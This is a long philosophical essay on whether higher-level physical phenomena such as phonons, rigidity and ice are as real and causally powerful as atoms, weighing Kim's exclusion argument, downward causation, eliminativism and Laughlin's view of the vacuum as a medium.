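One good reason to call a stone real is that it can break a window. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument in the late 1980s and 1990s that threatens this reason. Kim was mainly interested in the mind, and in how a pain or a belief can move someone's arm if the neurons already do all the work. But the same reasoning seems to apply to stones, rigidity and phonons. In a simple form, it has three premises:

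1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Higher-level properties are distinct from the physical properties they depend on.
3. Effects are not systematically caused twice over.

"Physical" here means belonging to the lowest level. It follows that higher-level properties never cause physical events, because something at the lowest level has already caused each one. Philosophers call the opening premise the *causal closure* of physics. This differs from the closure of a level, which concerns how well a level's own variables predict its future. The premise about double causes is compatible with coincidences, such as two people throwing rocks that hit a window at the same instant. It rules out only such a coincidence occurring every time something breaks.

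Suppose a billiard ball weighing 170 grams hits a window at 10 metres per second, breaks it and continues at 5. The ball has lost 0.85 kilogram-metres per second of momentum, which is the total lost by its roughly 10²⁵ atoms. If the ball had pushed the glass in addition to the push from its atoms, the glass would have received twice as much momentum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the window is broken once the atoms of the glass have moved far enough apart, so whatever moved them also broke the window. We therefore can't say that the ball's atoms cause only the motions of other atoms while the ball causes the breaking.

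To draw a conclusion about reality from this, we also need the principle that to be real is to have causal powers. Kim called this Alexander's dictum, after the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who in 1920 mocked the idea that something in nature could do nothing. By this principle, if the ball's rigidity does nothing, it is not real, and Laughlin is wrong to consider it as real as the atoms. Laughlin can't easily reject the principle, because his argument that phonons are real relies on what they do. In 2001 the philosopher Trenton Merricks used a similar argument to conclude that there are no baseballs, only atoms arranged in the shape of baseballs.

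Kim thought we should instead give up the premise that higher-level properties are distinct from lower-level ones. If a ball's rigidity just *is* the way its atoms are bound together, then there is only one cause, and we have two names for it.

### What Abbott concedes

Abbott accepts much of this argument. He says that either all forces reduce to the fundamental ones or nature contains strong emergence, and that "there is no third way." When two billiard balls collide, the electromagnetic force acts between them, and no fundamental force corresponds to kinetic energy. Kim had dismissively called interactions between higher-level things "epiphenomenal causation". Abbott adopts the idea but doesn't find such interactions "less worthy", and he still counts the balls as real.

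If higher-level things are powerless and only things with powers are real, they can't be "just as real" as atoms. Abbott could reject the second premise, Alexander's dictum, and say that the ball is real even though it does nothing. But he doesn't need to, because his reason for calling higher-level phenomena powerless is poor. He says that they are another way of perceiving the underlying phenomena, and that only the underlying phenomena act. But if Clark Kent is Superman seen in another way, Clark Kent can lift a car. And if the ball's impact is the combined impact of its atoms under another description, the ball's impact breaks the window. Abbott also points out that a run of the Game of Life is the same whether or not anyone notices the gliders, but removing a glider would change which cells come alive later.

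Abbott can therefore still defend the "just as real" claim by adopting Kim's solution, but then the ball has no power beyond what its atoms have together.

His inference from forces to causes is also too quick. The solidity of a billiard ball depends partly on the exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from sharing a quantum state. In 1967 Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved that matter made of electrons and nuclei does not collapse, and their proof relies on this principle. Yet the exclusion principle is not a fundamental force. If something can matter to what happens without being a force, even at the lowest level, then rigidity could make a difference even if it contributes no force of its own.

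### Causes that make a difference

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet patch. Being scarlet is a way of being red, so the two properties aren't rival causes, as two rocks might be. But it seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the patch was red, since it would have pecked at a crimson patch too. According to Yablo's principle of *proportionality*, a cause should include enough to produce its effect and no more. The window would also have broken if the ball had arrived slightly slower, or if its atoms had been vibrating differently. "A hard ball hit it fast" therefore fits the principle better than a list of 10²⁵ positions and velocities, which includes far more than the effect needed.

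Proportionality is too strict as a definition of a cause. If the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles its chin, then "seeing red or feeling a tickle" matches its behaviour better than "seeing red", but redness can still be the cause of this particular peck. The scarlet of the patch was also enough to make the pigeon peck, and proportionality gives no reason to call it powerless. Some philosophers also doubt that atomic arrangements are related to higher-level properties in the way scarlet is related to red.

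According to James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if one could change Y by intervening on X in a way that affects Y only through X. Laughlin's claim that phonons cause conventional superconductivity does well on this test. In 1950 two groups of physicists compared samples of mercury made of different isotopes, whose atoms have almost the same chemistry but different masses. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, which lowers the energy of the phonons. Raising the average atomic mass from 199.5 to 203.4 lowered the temperature at which mercury becomes superconducting from 4.185 to 4.146 kelvin, about as much as expected from the slower vibrations.

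A follower of Kim could object that a good experiment should hold other possible causes fixed, but nobody can change the phonons without changing the atoms, so perhaps the atoms caused the whole effect. Woodward replies that this rule doesn't apply to the things a property consists of. In a drug trial, researchers try to keep the patients' diets the same, but nobody asks them to give only one group the drug while keeping the molecules in both groups' pills identical. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with Woodward that Kim's problem depends on a tendentious idea of causation.

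List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, go further and argue that exclusion sometimes works in the opposite direction. On their account, a property causes an effect if the effect would occur with the property but not without it. The ball's fast impact meets both conditions. The exact arrangement of its atoms fails the second, because the ball would still have broken the window if a few atoms had been elsewhere. In this case, the higher-level property excludes the exact lower-level one as a cause.

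This result holds only if the effect is insensitive to how the atoms realize the higher-level property. If the ball had been moving barely fast enough to break the glass, a tiny change in its atoms might have saved the window, so their exact arrangement would have mattered. So which of the two properties is a cause varies from case to case. The quantum Hall effect meets List and Menzies's condition especially well. Moving one impurity in the chip leaves the resistance on a plateau unchanged, but going from two full Landau levels to one doubles it. (Effective information favours cruder descriptions for a similar reason.) Shapiro thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on whether a property's effects are sensitive to how it is realized.

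One can also describe the atoms less exactly, as being in one of the many arrangements that make up a hard ball moving fast enough to break the glass. This description also passes both of List and Menzies's tests, and it mentions only atoms. Their result therefore counts against the *exact* arrangement as the cause, but not against the atoms in general.

Kim would add that making a difference is not the same as producing an effect. He thought that a cause produces its effect, as the atoms do when they pass their momentum to the glass. By that standard, the exact arrangement is still a sufficient cause, even though many others would have had the same effect. List and Menzies can answer that scientists usually want to know what makes a difference. When an engineer asks why a window broke, "the ball was going too fast" is a correct causal answer that also helps prevent the next breakage.

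### Whether causal powers would drain away

In 2003 Ned Block objected that Kim's argument proves too much. If neurons do the causing rather than thoughts, then by the same reasoning molecules do it rather than neurons, atoms rather than molecules, and so on. If matter has no bottom level, which physicists have not ruled out, causal powers drain down from level to level without end, and nothing causes anything. Since some things do cause others, the argument must contain a mistake.

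Kim answered that powers drain away only if each level's properties are distinct from those of the level below, so the powers stay where they are if the properties are identical. He also denied that the argument takes powers from wholes and gives them to their parts. A ten-kilogram table can tip a scale that none of its parts could tip alone, and having that mass just is having parts whose masses add up to ten kilograms. Block doubted that such identities are generally available, because the same higher-level property can arise in different substrates. Kim could reply that they hold case by case, so that rigidity is one arrangement of parts in iron and another in ice. Holubenko reviewed Block's objections in 2024 and concluded that none of them overcomes Kim's argument.

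Kim's answer seems right for billiard balls, but it makes his position much less opposed to Laughlin's. A ball can break a window that no single atom could break, and a reductionist who accepts this can hardly say that the ball causes nothing.

### Whether higher levels act on lower ones

Some physicists reject causal closure and defend downward causation, the action of wholes on their parts. McKenzie, in the July 2026 version of the review *Emergence*, gives an example in which influence seems to run both ways. The molecules of a gas in an insulated cylinder push on the piston, and slowly pushing the piston in raises the molecules' average energy. For a gas such as helium, halving the volume this way multiplies the absolute temperature by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 per cent, however the individual molecules were moving.

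The position of the piston therefore makes a difference to the molecules, but they still follow the laws of collisions. A molecule that approaches at 500 metres per second and meets a wall advancing at 1 metre per second bounces back at 502, and many such collisions heat the gas.

Any supposed case of downward causation faces the same dilemma. Suppose we calculate what some particles should do from the microscopic laws and the complete state of the particles and everything around them. If the particles do something else, the microscopic laws are wrong or incomplete. If they do what we calculated, the higher level adds nothing to the causes already at work.

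The claim that the laws are incomplete is coherent. The basic equation of quantum mechanics does not specify which forces exist, so physicists could add one that appears only in certain complex arrangements. The problem is the lack of evidence for such forces, and the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's 1992 verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for them.

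Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, argues that the physics of crystals already shows the microscopic laws to be incomplete. Call the microscopic theory m, and let C be an averaging process that turns it into a large-scale theory M = C(m). Let S be a shift of everything to one side. The microscopic laws are the same everywhere, so S(m) = m. If shifting and averaging can happen in either order, then

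S(M) = S(C(m)) = C(S(m)) = C(m) = M.

The microscopic theory is the same everywhere, so the large-scale theory should be too. In a crystal it isn't, because the atoms sit at particular points. Ellis concludes that physicists must add to the microscopic theory something they learned from the crystal, such as its lattice or its phonons. He takes this as a sign that the crystal acts on its electrons.

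The argument confuses the symmetry of the laws with the symmetry of the things that obey them. The laws of motion don't favour any point in space, yet every billiard ball is somewhere. Ellis's own equation for the matter in a transistor includes a position Rᵢ for each nucleus. An electron at position r has an energy of attraction to the nuclei of

−Σ Zᵢe² / (4πε₀|Rᵢ − r|),

where Zᵢ is the number of protons in nucleus i and ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electric forces. Moving the electron and all the nuclei together leaves this energy unchanged, but moving only the electron changes it. The uneven landscape through which electrons move in a crystal is therefore already in the microscopic theory, once one specifies where the nuclei are. Ellis also accepts that crystals form by *weak* emergence, so the microscopic theory explains the pattern of the nuclei as well.

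His example of a computer is more persuasive. A program determines the voltages on the computer's transistors, and these determine where electrons flow. Running a different algorithm would change the flow, so the algorithm is a cause by Woodward's standard. Ellis says that the physics of the electrons and nuclei could never by itself yield the logic of the program. But the voltage on a transistor comes from charges elsewhere in the machine, and a microscopic description of the whole machine would include them. The electrons in one transistor are not causally closed, just as a billiard ball struck by a cue is not, but Kim's premise is about the closure of the physical world as a whole.

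Ellis comes close to Abbott's view that theories at every level are equally valid, but he argues from downward causation, which Abbott rules out.

Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, objects to enlarging the description in this way. Every object gives off heat radiation and is subject to gravity, which nothing can block, so the description would eventually have to include the entire universe. Drossel adds that the expansion of the universe and its special initial state do not result from interactions between particles. This is a good point against anyone who thinks the laws alone determine everything. But Weinberg explicitly made an exception for initial conditions and historical accidents, and causal closure requires only that later physical events have physical causes.

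Drossel also argues that chance in quantum mechanics leaves room for higher levels to act. An excited atom normally emits light at an unpredictable moment, but in a small cavity of the wrong size it can't emit the light. The cavity changes the odds, but quantum theory predicts this change from the electromagnetic fields that can exist between the cavity's walls. If a higher level changed the odds in a way the theory didn't predict, physicists could detect this by counting outcomes.

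Drossel accepts that the microscopic theory fails on the measurement problem, because the equation of quantum mechanics leads to a combination of different readings, while physicists always see just one. Leggett, whom Drossel quotes, thinks that quantum mechanics must therefore break down somewhere between the atom and the human mind. Drossel and Ellis proposed in 2018 that the large-scale, classical surroundings of a quantum system produce the single result. If Drossel and Ellis are right, large objects have causal power of their own, because they affect small ones in a way that the standard equation leaves out.

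Experiments have not found such a breakdown. In 2026 Sebastian Pedalino, Markus Arndt and colleagues published interference patterns made by clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, which shows that each cluster travelled as a wave spread over much more than its own width. Quantum mechanics therefore still works for objects thousands of times heavier than an atom. This doesn't refute Drossel and Ellis, because a cluster flying through a vacuum is very different from a warm measuring device. But other physicists explain single results without changing the equation, for instance by accepting many worlds, so even the measurement problem does not establish that wholes have powers of their own.

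### Knots, links and entangled electrons

McLeish, Pexton and Lancaster (2019), in *Emergence and topological order in classical and quantum systems*, look for emergence in *topology*, the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. One of their examples is a material made of polymers, long chains of small molecular units. If chemists join the two ends of each chain while the chains lie across one another, the resulting rings link up like chain mail and the material is an elastic solid. If they make the rings in a dilute solution and then remove the liquid, the rings remain unlinked and the material flows. The units and the forces between neighbouring units are the same in both materials.

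The difference lies in the *winding numbers*, which count how many times one ring loops around another. These numbers never change unless a ring breaks, because the chains can't pass through each other. They also affect the shape of each ring. In the linked material, the width of a ring grows roughly as the square root of the number of units. Long unlinked rings crumple, and their width grows roughly as the cube root. A ring of a million units is therefore about 1,000 steps across in the linked material and about 100 when unlinked.

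McLeish and colleagues argue that no explanation of this behaviour can leave out the topology, so we should count the topology as part of what exists. They don't insist on calling it a cause, but it would pass Woodward's test, since cutting the rings and relinking them would turn the liquid into a solid.

But the dilemma also applies to topology. A formula that Carl Friedrich Gauss found in 1833 gives the winding numbers from the positions of the units. The chains can't cross because their units repel one another at close range. In 2011 Jonathan Halverson, Kurt Kremer and colleagues simulated unlinked rings by following only the units and the forces between them, and the rings still became compact. The winding numbers identify which facts about the units matter, but they exert no force on them.

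The other main example, the fractional quantum Hall fluid, raises a problem for a simple picture of the lowest level as a collection of separate parts. Its electrons are *entangled*, meaning their joint state contains information missing from their separate states. For example, two entangled electrons can have spins that are individually random but always opposite. A complete description of each electron on its own would leave out the fact that the spins are opposite. McLeish and colleagues conclude that the parts taken separately do not determine the whole.

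They are right about this, but it doesn't violate causal closure, because the equation of quantum mechanics applies to the joint state of all the electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that entanglement concerns the values of properties the particles already have, such as spin, and does not give them a new kind of power. A 2013 post on McKenzie's blog, *Is there any difference in the nature of emergence*, also rejects the idea that quantum emergence is strong and classical emergence weak.

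Drossel and Ellis's proposal about measurement is therefore the only one of these that would give higher levels independent causal power, and it needs experimental support. The arguments of Yablo, Woodward, and List and Menzies establish that higher levels are causally relevant, as do the examples of the computer and the polymer rings once we set aside the claim that the microscopic laws are incomplete. Causal relevance is enough for Laughlin's claim that phonons are as real as electrons. Mercury's phonons help make it a superconductor, although every force involved acts between its electrons and nuclei.

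## The argument that higher levels exist only derivatively

A critic could accept that phonons help make mercury a superconductor and still rank them below electrons. Once the electrons and nuclei are in place and moving in the right way, nothing more is needed for the phonons to exist. The same is true of ice and its molecules. Some critics conclude from this that there is really no ice, others that ice is nothing in addition to its molecules, and others that ice belongs to our descriptions of the world and not to the world itself.

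### Molecules arranged icewise

In the 1990 book *Material Beings*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there are no tables, only simple particles arranged "tablewise", though he made an exception for living things. Philosophers call this view *eliminativism*. Applied to ice, it means that there are only molecules arranged icewise. Van Inwagen did not think that people talk nonsense when they ask for a table by the window. He compared them to someone who says that the sun has moved behind the elms, which is true enough for everyday purposes even though the sun did not move.

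The main argument for this view is economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of weak emergence already agree that the facts of basic physics fix all the other facts, so they could treat sentences about cells and cats as sentences about arrangements of particles, and leave cells and cats off the list of what exists. In 2013 Theodore Sider added that a theory without composite things needs fewer basic concepts, because it can do without the concept of a part. Observation cannot settle this, since molecules arranged icewise look and feel exactly like ice.

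An eliminativist can accept most of Laughlin's physics, including that ponds freeze at a definite temperature and that molecules arranged icewise will hold up a skater. Eliminativists disagree with Laughlin about whether molecules arranged this way make up something in addition to the molecules.

### A free lunch

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that the rigidity of ice adds nothing to what exists beyond the atoms and their arrangement, but he didn't conclude that there is no ice. In 1997 he wrote that what supervenes is "no addition of being", and called it an ontological free lunch. If one person is 180 centimetres tall and another is 170, it follows that the first is taller, and an inventory of the world need not list this as an extra item. By the same principle, an inventory that lists all the atoms and how they are arranged need not list rigidity.

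But if ice exists because its molecules exist and are arranged in a certain way, denying that it exists doesn't make a theory simpler. Jonathan Schaffer made this a general principle in 2015, arguing that economy should count only *fundamental* things. Chemists consider it a triumph that three kinds of particle make up more than a hundred elements, and they don't hold the number of elements against the theory. An eliminativist can insist that a derivative thing is still one more thing, but it is hard to see why that should count against a theory when the extra thing brings no new laws or forces.

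The weak point in Armstrong's principle is its reliance on supervenience. If numbers exist, they presumably exist whatever else does, so the number seven cannot differ without a difference in some particular pebble. The number seven therefore supervenes on the pebble, but nobody would say it is nothing over and above the pebble. Supervenience can also fail to show what depends on what. In 1994 Kit Fine gave the example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither can exist without the other, yet the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round.

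Examples like these led philosophers to talk about *grounding*, the relation between two things when one exists in virtue of the other. In 2009 Schaffer argued that numbers and tables obviously exist and that the interesting question is what grounds them. On this view, derivative existence is a way of existing, because a table must exist to be grounded in its molecules.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers that ice is unreal because it depends on molecules, but it doesn't answer van Inwagen, who would say there is no ice for the molecules to ground. It also gives up independence, since being grounded in something is what makes a thing derivative. Partly because of entanglement, Schaffer thinks that the universe as a whole is the one fundamental thing and that its parts, including every electron, are derivative.

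### One level in the territory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes popular essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued against higher levels in a different way in his 2008 essay *Reductionism*. He describes meeting a former naval gunner who believed that calculating a shell's path with relativity instead of Newton's laws would give the wrong answer. Relativity would give a slightly more accurate answer, though for a shell moving at a kilometre per second the two theories differ by less than one part in 10¹⁰. The gunner had mistaken a fact about calculation, that Newton's laws are the sensible ones to use, for a fact about how shells move.

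Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about levels. We need one model of an airplane that contains wings and another that contains quarks, because no computer could design an airplane quark by quark. But he thinks the reality these models describe has only one level, and that the wings play no separate part in determining where the airplane goes.

In another essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes explaining something from explaining it away, which separates his view from the eliminativism it resembles. Rainbows still exist after physicists explained them by the way light bends in water droplets, whereas geologists' explanation of what went on in mines showed that there were no gnomes there. The physicist Sean Carroll agrees in the blog post *Downward Causation* that a phenomenon is not an illusion just because it can be reduced to a lower level.

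Yudkowsky mainly denies that wings have their own laws that could override the laws of quarks, but Laughlin's examples don't need such laws. The distinction between map and territory may not give us a reason to rank quarks above wings, because the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, is also a map. A contour line on a hiking map shows the real height of the ground, even though there is no line on the ground itself. Similarly, "wing" may refer to something in the territory even though it is a word in one of our models.

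Some facts about levels also hold whether or not anyone describes them. If a gas in two chambers has a closed description in terms of the number of molecules on each side, it would have that description even if nobody had ever counted them. Wallace similarly argues that tigers are objective enough to matter to a deer.

### The charge that "emergence" explains nothing

Readers of Yudkowsky's essays have argued online about whether Laughlin is simply confused. One of them searched for Laughlin's objections to reductionism, found a long paper, and attacked it as Laughlin's own. Someone else almost certainly wrote it, because it refers to Laughlin and Pines in the third person and relies on Ellis, whose idea that organized matter has unique properties also appears in Physics Today's *physics and the real world*. The reader's complaints about how the paper treats consciousness and DNA are therefore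 not evidence against Laughlin.

Two more general complaints do concern Laughlin. Yudkowsky argues in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that calling intelligence "emergent" leads to no new predictions, so one could as well call it magical. Leggett, a condensed matter physicist, reached the same verdict in his review of Laughlin's book. He wrote that emergence is "completely vacuous" as an explanatory principle, a label for a miscellany of things that physicists already understood.

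This is a fair criticism of the word "emergent", since "the Hall resistance is exact because it is emergent" explains nothing. But Laughlin's theory of the ν = 1/3 state does more than apply a label, because it gives a wavefunction and predicts a charge of e/3, which experimenters then found. One participant in the online argument likewise pointed out that physicists use "emergent" to classify laws and rely on the laws themselves to explain things.

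The other complaint is that emergence would require special cases in the laws of nature. If organization made particles behave differently from what the basic laws predict, the universe would need a further rule that applied only when particles formed, say, a human body. A theory without special cases is simpler, and nobody has found a case that requires such a rule. The critic imagined the universe as a simulation and argued that it would only have to run the program for quarks, without a separate program for waking up in the morning.

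That is a good argument against strong emergence, but it does not count against Laughlin's examples, because the electrons in a Hall fluid always obey ordinary quantum mechanics. Laughlin's defenders still offered several replies.

The simplest example was software. Someone who knows every instruction that a computer can carry out learns little about a program from studying the circuits. The critics answered that engineers design computers to keep the layers separate, whereas natural systems are not designed that way. They also noted that the circuits matter a great deal for predicting whether the computer will catch fire. Software shows that a level can be nearly self-contained. Whether the same is true of any natural level has to be determined case by case, and the Hall plateaus are evidence that it is true of some.

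Another defender, a physicist by training, compared superfluid helium with water full of bacteria. The two contain roughly the same mixture of protons, neutrons and electrons and obey the same equation, yet they behave differently. Helium and diamond are a more exact example. Three helium atoms contain as many protons, neutrons and electrons as one carbon atom, so about twelve grams of superfluid helium, which flows without friction, contain the same numbers of all three as twelve grams of diamond, which is among the hardest substances known.

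The critics replied that reductionists never claimed to predict anything from a list of ingredients alone, and that the equation accounts for the difference once we also specify the particles' initial state. They are right, so the example fails as an argument against reductionism. It does show that a complete account of diamond has to mention how its particles are arranged, but eliminativists accept this too and use the word "diamondwise" to describe that arrangement.

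Yudkowsky's followers maintained that if a detailed model and a cruder one disagree, the detailed one will be more accurate. The best reply, from the physicist, was that in many systems the details average out completely, so a theory without them can be as accurate as anyone likes. On a Hall plateau, knowing where every impurity lies doesn't change the predicted resistance, so the two models are equally accurate. Newton's laws, by contrast, are always slightly less accurate than relativity. The gunner's shell is therefore a misleading model for higher levels in general, since some of them are more than approximations we accept because our computers are too slow.

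### Explanation as a reason to believe

None of this answers van Inwagen, because he can accept every higher-level law as a law about arrangements of particles. Several philosophers reply that we should believe in whatever our best explanations need, and that these explanations need more than particles.

Wallace believes that some planets in NGC 1300, a galaxy 65 million light years away, have atmospheres. Nobody will ever see them, but good theories imply that they exist. In the same way, good theories of hunting include tigers. Following the molecules in India's Kanha National Park would take about 10³⁵ simultaneous equations. Wallace says that even a perfect simulation wouldn't explain anything, because the park itself is already one, running in real time, and it doesn't make the tigers' behaviour any less puzzling.

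Wallace accepts that the facts about molecules determine all the facts about tigers. But scientists can't use a mechanical procedure to work out from the molecules that they should look for tigers. Someone has to think of describing the molecules in terms of tigers and then discover that the description works extremely well. McKenzie makes the related point that knowing the rules of chess does not make anyone a grandmaster.

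An eliminativist will reply that this is a fact about us. We find it useful to talk about tigers because we can't keep track of molecules, and what is useful to people is a poor guide to what exists. Eleanor Knox's 2016 paper on explanation suggests an answer. Knox distinguishes leaving out details, as a map does when it omits footpaths, from changing the quantities one uses. Some explanations become available only after such a change, and Knox calls these *novel*.

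The row of masses and springs shows the difference. If a single sound wave runs along a row of a thousand masses, all thousand move, so we can't describe the wave by ignoring some of them. But we can replace the thousand displacements with a thousand other quantities, each a weighted sum of all the displacements that gives the strength of one possible wave. No information is lost. Nearly all the new quantities are zero, and we can ignore all but one or two. Alexander Franklin and Knox argued in 2018 that phonons are emergent for this reason. This simplification depends on the forces between the masses, which let each wave travel without disturbing the others, and not on anyone's limited memory.

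In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Katie Robertson went on to say when we should believe that a higher-level thing exists. They require novelty of this general kind, and also that the higher-level quantities *screen off* the lower-level ones, so that once the higher-level quantities are known, the lower-level details make no further difference to the prediction. Viruses meet both requirements, even though biochemists can explain many of their properties in terms of their molecules. A trout-turkey, David Lewis's name for the front half of a trout together with the back half of a turkey, fails because it doesn't help explain anything.

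These arguments don't disprove eliminativism, because an eliminativist can say that the thousand masses are moving "phononwise" and that this explains everything the phonon was supposed to explain. But physicists came to believe in electrons because electrons explained the behaviour of cathode rays, and someone who accepts that inference needs a reason to reject it for phonons. The fact that phonons are made of other things is a weak reason, because atoms are too.

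### Having fewer powers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jessica Wilson proposes that a higher-level feature is distinct from the lower-level feature that realizes it because it has only some of that feature's causal powers. The exact arrangement of the molecules in a sheet of ice can hold up a skater and scatter X-rays into a precise pattern of spots. The sheet's rigidity can hold up the skater but can't scatter the X-rays. Rigidity is therefore a different feature from the arrangement, but it doesn't add anything to physics, because it has no power that the arrangement lacks.

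Wilson has also expressed the idea in terms of *degrees of freedom*, the independent numbers needed to describe a system's state. A gram of ice contains about 10²³ atoms, and each atom's position takes three numbers to specify, so specifying them all takes about 3 × 10²³. As a rigid body, the same piece of ice has only six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. The forces between the atoms remove the rest, whether or not anyone describes the ice.

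Critics can ask why we should believe in the smaller set of powers as well as the larger. If the molecules can do everything that rigidity can do, rigidity looks redundant. Wilson answers, much as Yablo does about the pigeon, that something can be the relevant cause because it has fewer powers. For example, a thirsty person who reaches for a glass would have done so even if the underlying brain state had been slightly different.

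This gives rigidity its own set of powers, and so good reason to consider it distinct from any particular arrangement of molecules. It doesn't make rigidity independent of molecules, because they also have every one of its powers. Explanatory arguments don't establish independence either. They give us reason to believe in phonons as firmly as in electrons, and they show that we can often reason about phonons without mentioning atoms, but a phonon still can't exist without a crystal.

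Defenders of strong emergence want more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to make sense of their view, by separating two meanings of "fundamental". Something is *basic* if it depends on no arrangement of other things. It is fundamental in a looser sense if it isn't made up of such an arrangement, even if it needs one to appear. A new force that existed only in living cells would be fundamental in this looser sense but not basic. Ice is neither, because it is an arrangement of molecules. Morrison instead claims that principles are fundamental, in particular symmetry breaking and localization. A principle that many different materials share may well be fundamental, but each material still depends just as much on its atoms.

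### The vacuum as a medium

Laughlin also replies that electrons may themselves be derivative, in which case being derivative is no reason to rank phonons below them. Laughlin and Pines argue that ordinary matter has most of the features that physicists usually think are unique to empty space. If so, the vacuum could be a medium in its lowest-energy state, and electrons could be collective excitations of that medium.

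Drossel points out that the equation Laughlin and Pines call the Theory of Everything is itself a protectorate, because it holds only at low energies and does not depend on the details of any deeper theory. It treats each nucleus as a point with a mass and a charge, although a nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which consist of quarks. The masses of a proton's quarks add up to only about one per cent of the proton's mass. The rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the fields that bind them. Nuclei provide more than 99.9 per cent of the mass of any piece of ice, so nearly all the mass in an eliminativist's description of ice belongs to things that are themselves composite.

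The electron is a harder case, because experiments have found no inner structure in it down to about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. But a collective excitation need not have smaller parts inside it, and a phonon has none. In quantum field theory, an electron is an excitation of a field that fills all of space. Franklin and Knox observe that phonons relate to a crystal in almost exactly the way particles relate to a quantum field.

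The row of masses shows how far the resemblance goes. Add an extra spring of stiffness κ that ties each mass to its own spot. The frequency of a wave is then given by

ω² = κ/m + (4K/m) sin²(ka/2),

and for long waves the last term is approximately s²k², where s = a√(K/m) is the speed of sound without the extra springs. One quantum of the wave has energy E = hω/2π and momentum p = hk/2π. Writing E₀ for the energy at zero momentum, we get

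E² = E₀² + s²p².

Einstein's formula for the energy of a particle of mass M is E² = (Mc²)² + c²p². The formula for the masses and springs has the same form, even though nothing about them is relativistic. The speed of sound replaces the speed of light, and the extra springs supply the mass.

Laughlin and Pines put most weight on *renormalizability*. Calculations in quantum field theory tend to give infinite answers. In a renormalizable theory, one can absorb all the infinities into a few measured quantities, such as the mass and charge of the electron, and everything else is then finite. The Standard Model has this property, and for a long time physicists required it of any acceptable theory. Laughlin and Pines reply that the same property appears in ordinary matter at low energies, both in superconductors and near certain phase transitions at absolute zero called quantum critical points.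 It appears there because the interactions that would spoil it fade at large scales. Laughlin and Pines call the belief that renormalizability constrains the ultimate theory "an unfalsifiable article of faith".

Most particle physicists now agree about renormalizability. Suppose the deeper theory belongs to the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts, where gravity between particles becomes strong. The typical leftover interactions shrink as the square of the energy, so they would be around 10³⁰ times weaker at the Large Hadron Collider, which reaches about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts. Weinberg, who disagreed with Laughlin about much else, also came to regard the Standard Model as an effective theory. In 1979 he worked out that the largest of these leftover interactions should give neutrinos a tiny mass. Experiments have since shown that neutrinos have mass, and if this interaction is the reason,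 the measured values point to new physics at around 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts.

But this supports only part of Laughlin's conclusion. The argument from fading interactions gives us reason to think that something lies beneath the Standard Model. Because it works for almost any deeper theory, including string theory, it gives us no reason to think that what lies beneath resembles a material.

### Helium-3 and string-nets

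Laughlin and Pines also give more specific analogues from the laboratory. They say that the Higgs mechanism, which gives some elementary particles their mass, is superconductivity "with a few technical modifications". They also cite superfluid helium-3, which forms a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. In one of its phases, some quasi-particles obey the equation for massless relativistic particles, and distortions of the fluid act on them as electric and magnetic fields act on charges. The physicist Grigory Volovik has developed this comparison at length. In 1997 he and his colleagues reported that the force on moving vortices in helium-3 matched an equation that particle physicists apply to the creation of matter in the early universe.

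Michael Levin and Xiao-Gang Wen proposed a more ambitious model in 2005. It begins with a grid of simple quantum magnets, none of which resembles light or an electron. The interactions favour states in which the magnets that point up form closed strings, and in the ground state a tangle of these *string-nets* fills the grid. Ripples in the tangle obey the equations that describe light. The ends of broken strings in the same tangle behave like charged particles, and in some versions of the model these particles are fermions, like electrons.

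Experimenters have made some of the ingredients. In 2021 a group at Google prepared the simplest kind of string-net state with 31 quantum bits, though that kind has no light-like excitations. In 2025 Bin Gao, Pengcheng Dai and colleagues reported evidence from neutron scattering for such excitations in a crystal of cerium, zirconium and oxygen.

These examples show that a medium can produce things much like electrons and light, but not that our vacuum is such a medium, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. The weak nuclear force acts only on left-handed particles, while models on a grid tend to produce right-handed partners that it also acts on. Wen and others have proposed ways to avoid this. Levin and Wen's model also lacks gravity, and the version of gravity in helium-3 does not obey Einstein's equations.

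Relativity may be the most serious difficulty. In a material, different excitations usually have different top speeds. In steel, for example, the two kinds of sound travel at about 5,900 and 3,200 metres per second. In the vacuum, however, electrons and light have the same limiting speed to better than one part in 10¹³. A medium could have this property, but it would need an explanation.

A medium might also be detectable at very short wavelengths. In the row of masses, waves slow down as their wavelength approaches the spacing. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a very energetic photon that had travelled for about seven billion years and arrived within a second of the start of the burst that produced it. This rules out some kinds of medium. But if space were like the row of masses, with a spacing equal to the Planck length of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the photon would have arrived only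 about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds late, a delay too small for any instrument to detect.

Laughlin and Pines admit that nobody knows whether the vacuum is close to a critical point of this kind, and they explain that protection hides the microscopic details from anyone working at low energies. But if protection prevents low-energy experiments from supporting a fundamental theory of the vacuum, it also prevents them from supporting an emergent one. Leggett thought that Laughlin's ideas on this subject were no closer to a test than the string theories Laughlin derides in his book.

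### Whether there is a bottom level

If Laughlin is right about the vacuum, anyone who says phonons are less real because they are derivative must say the same about electrons. Van Inwagen would have to eliminate electrons along with tables, and could no longer say what there is, only that something is arranged electronwise. In Armstrong's terms, electrons would be no addition of being. Most people would probably conclude that being derivative doesn't make a thing less real, which Laughlin's thesis requires.

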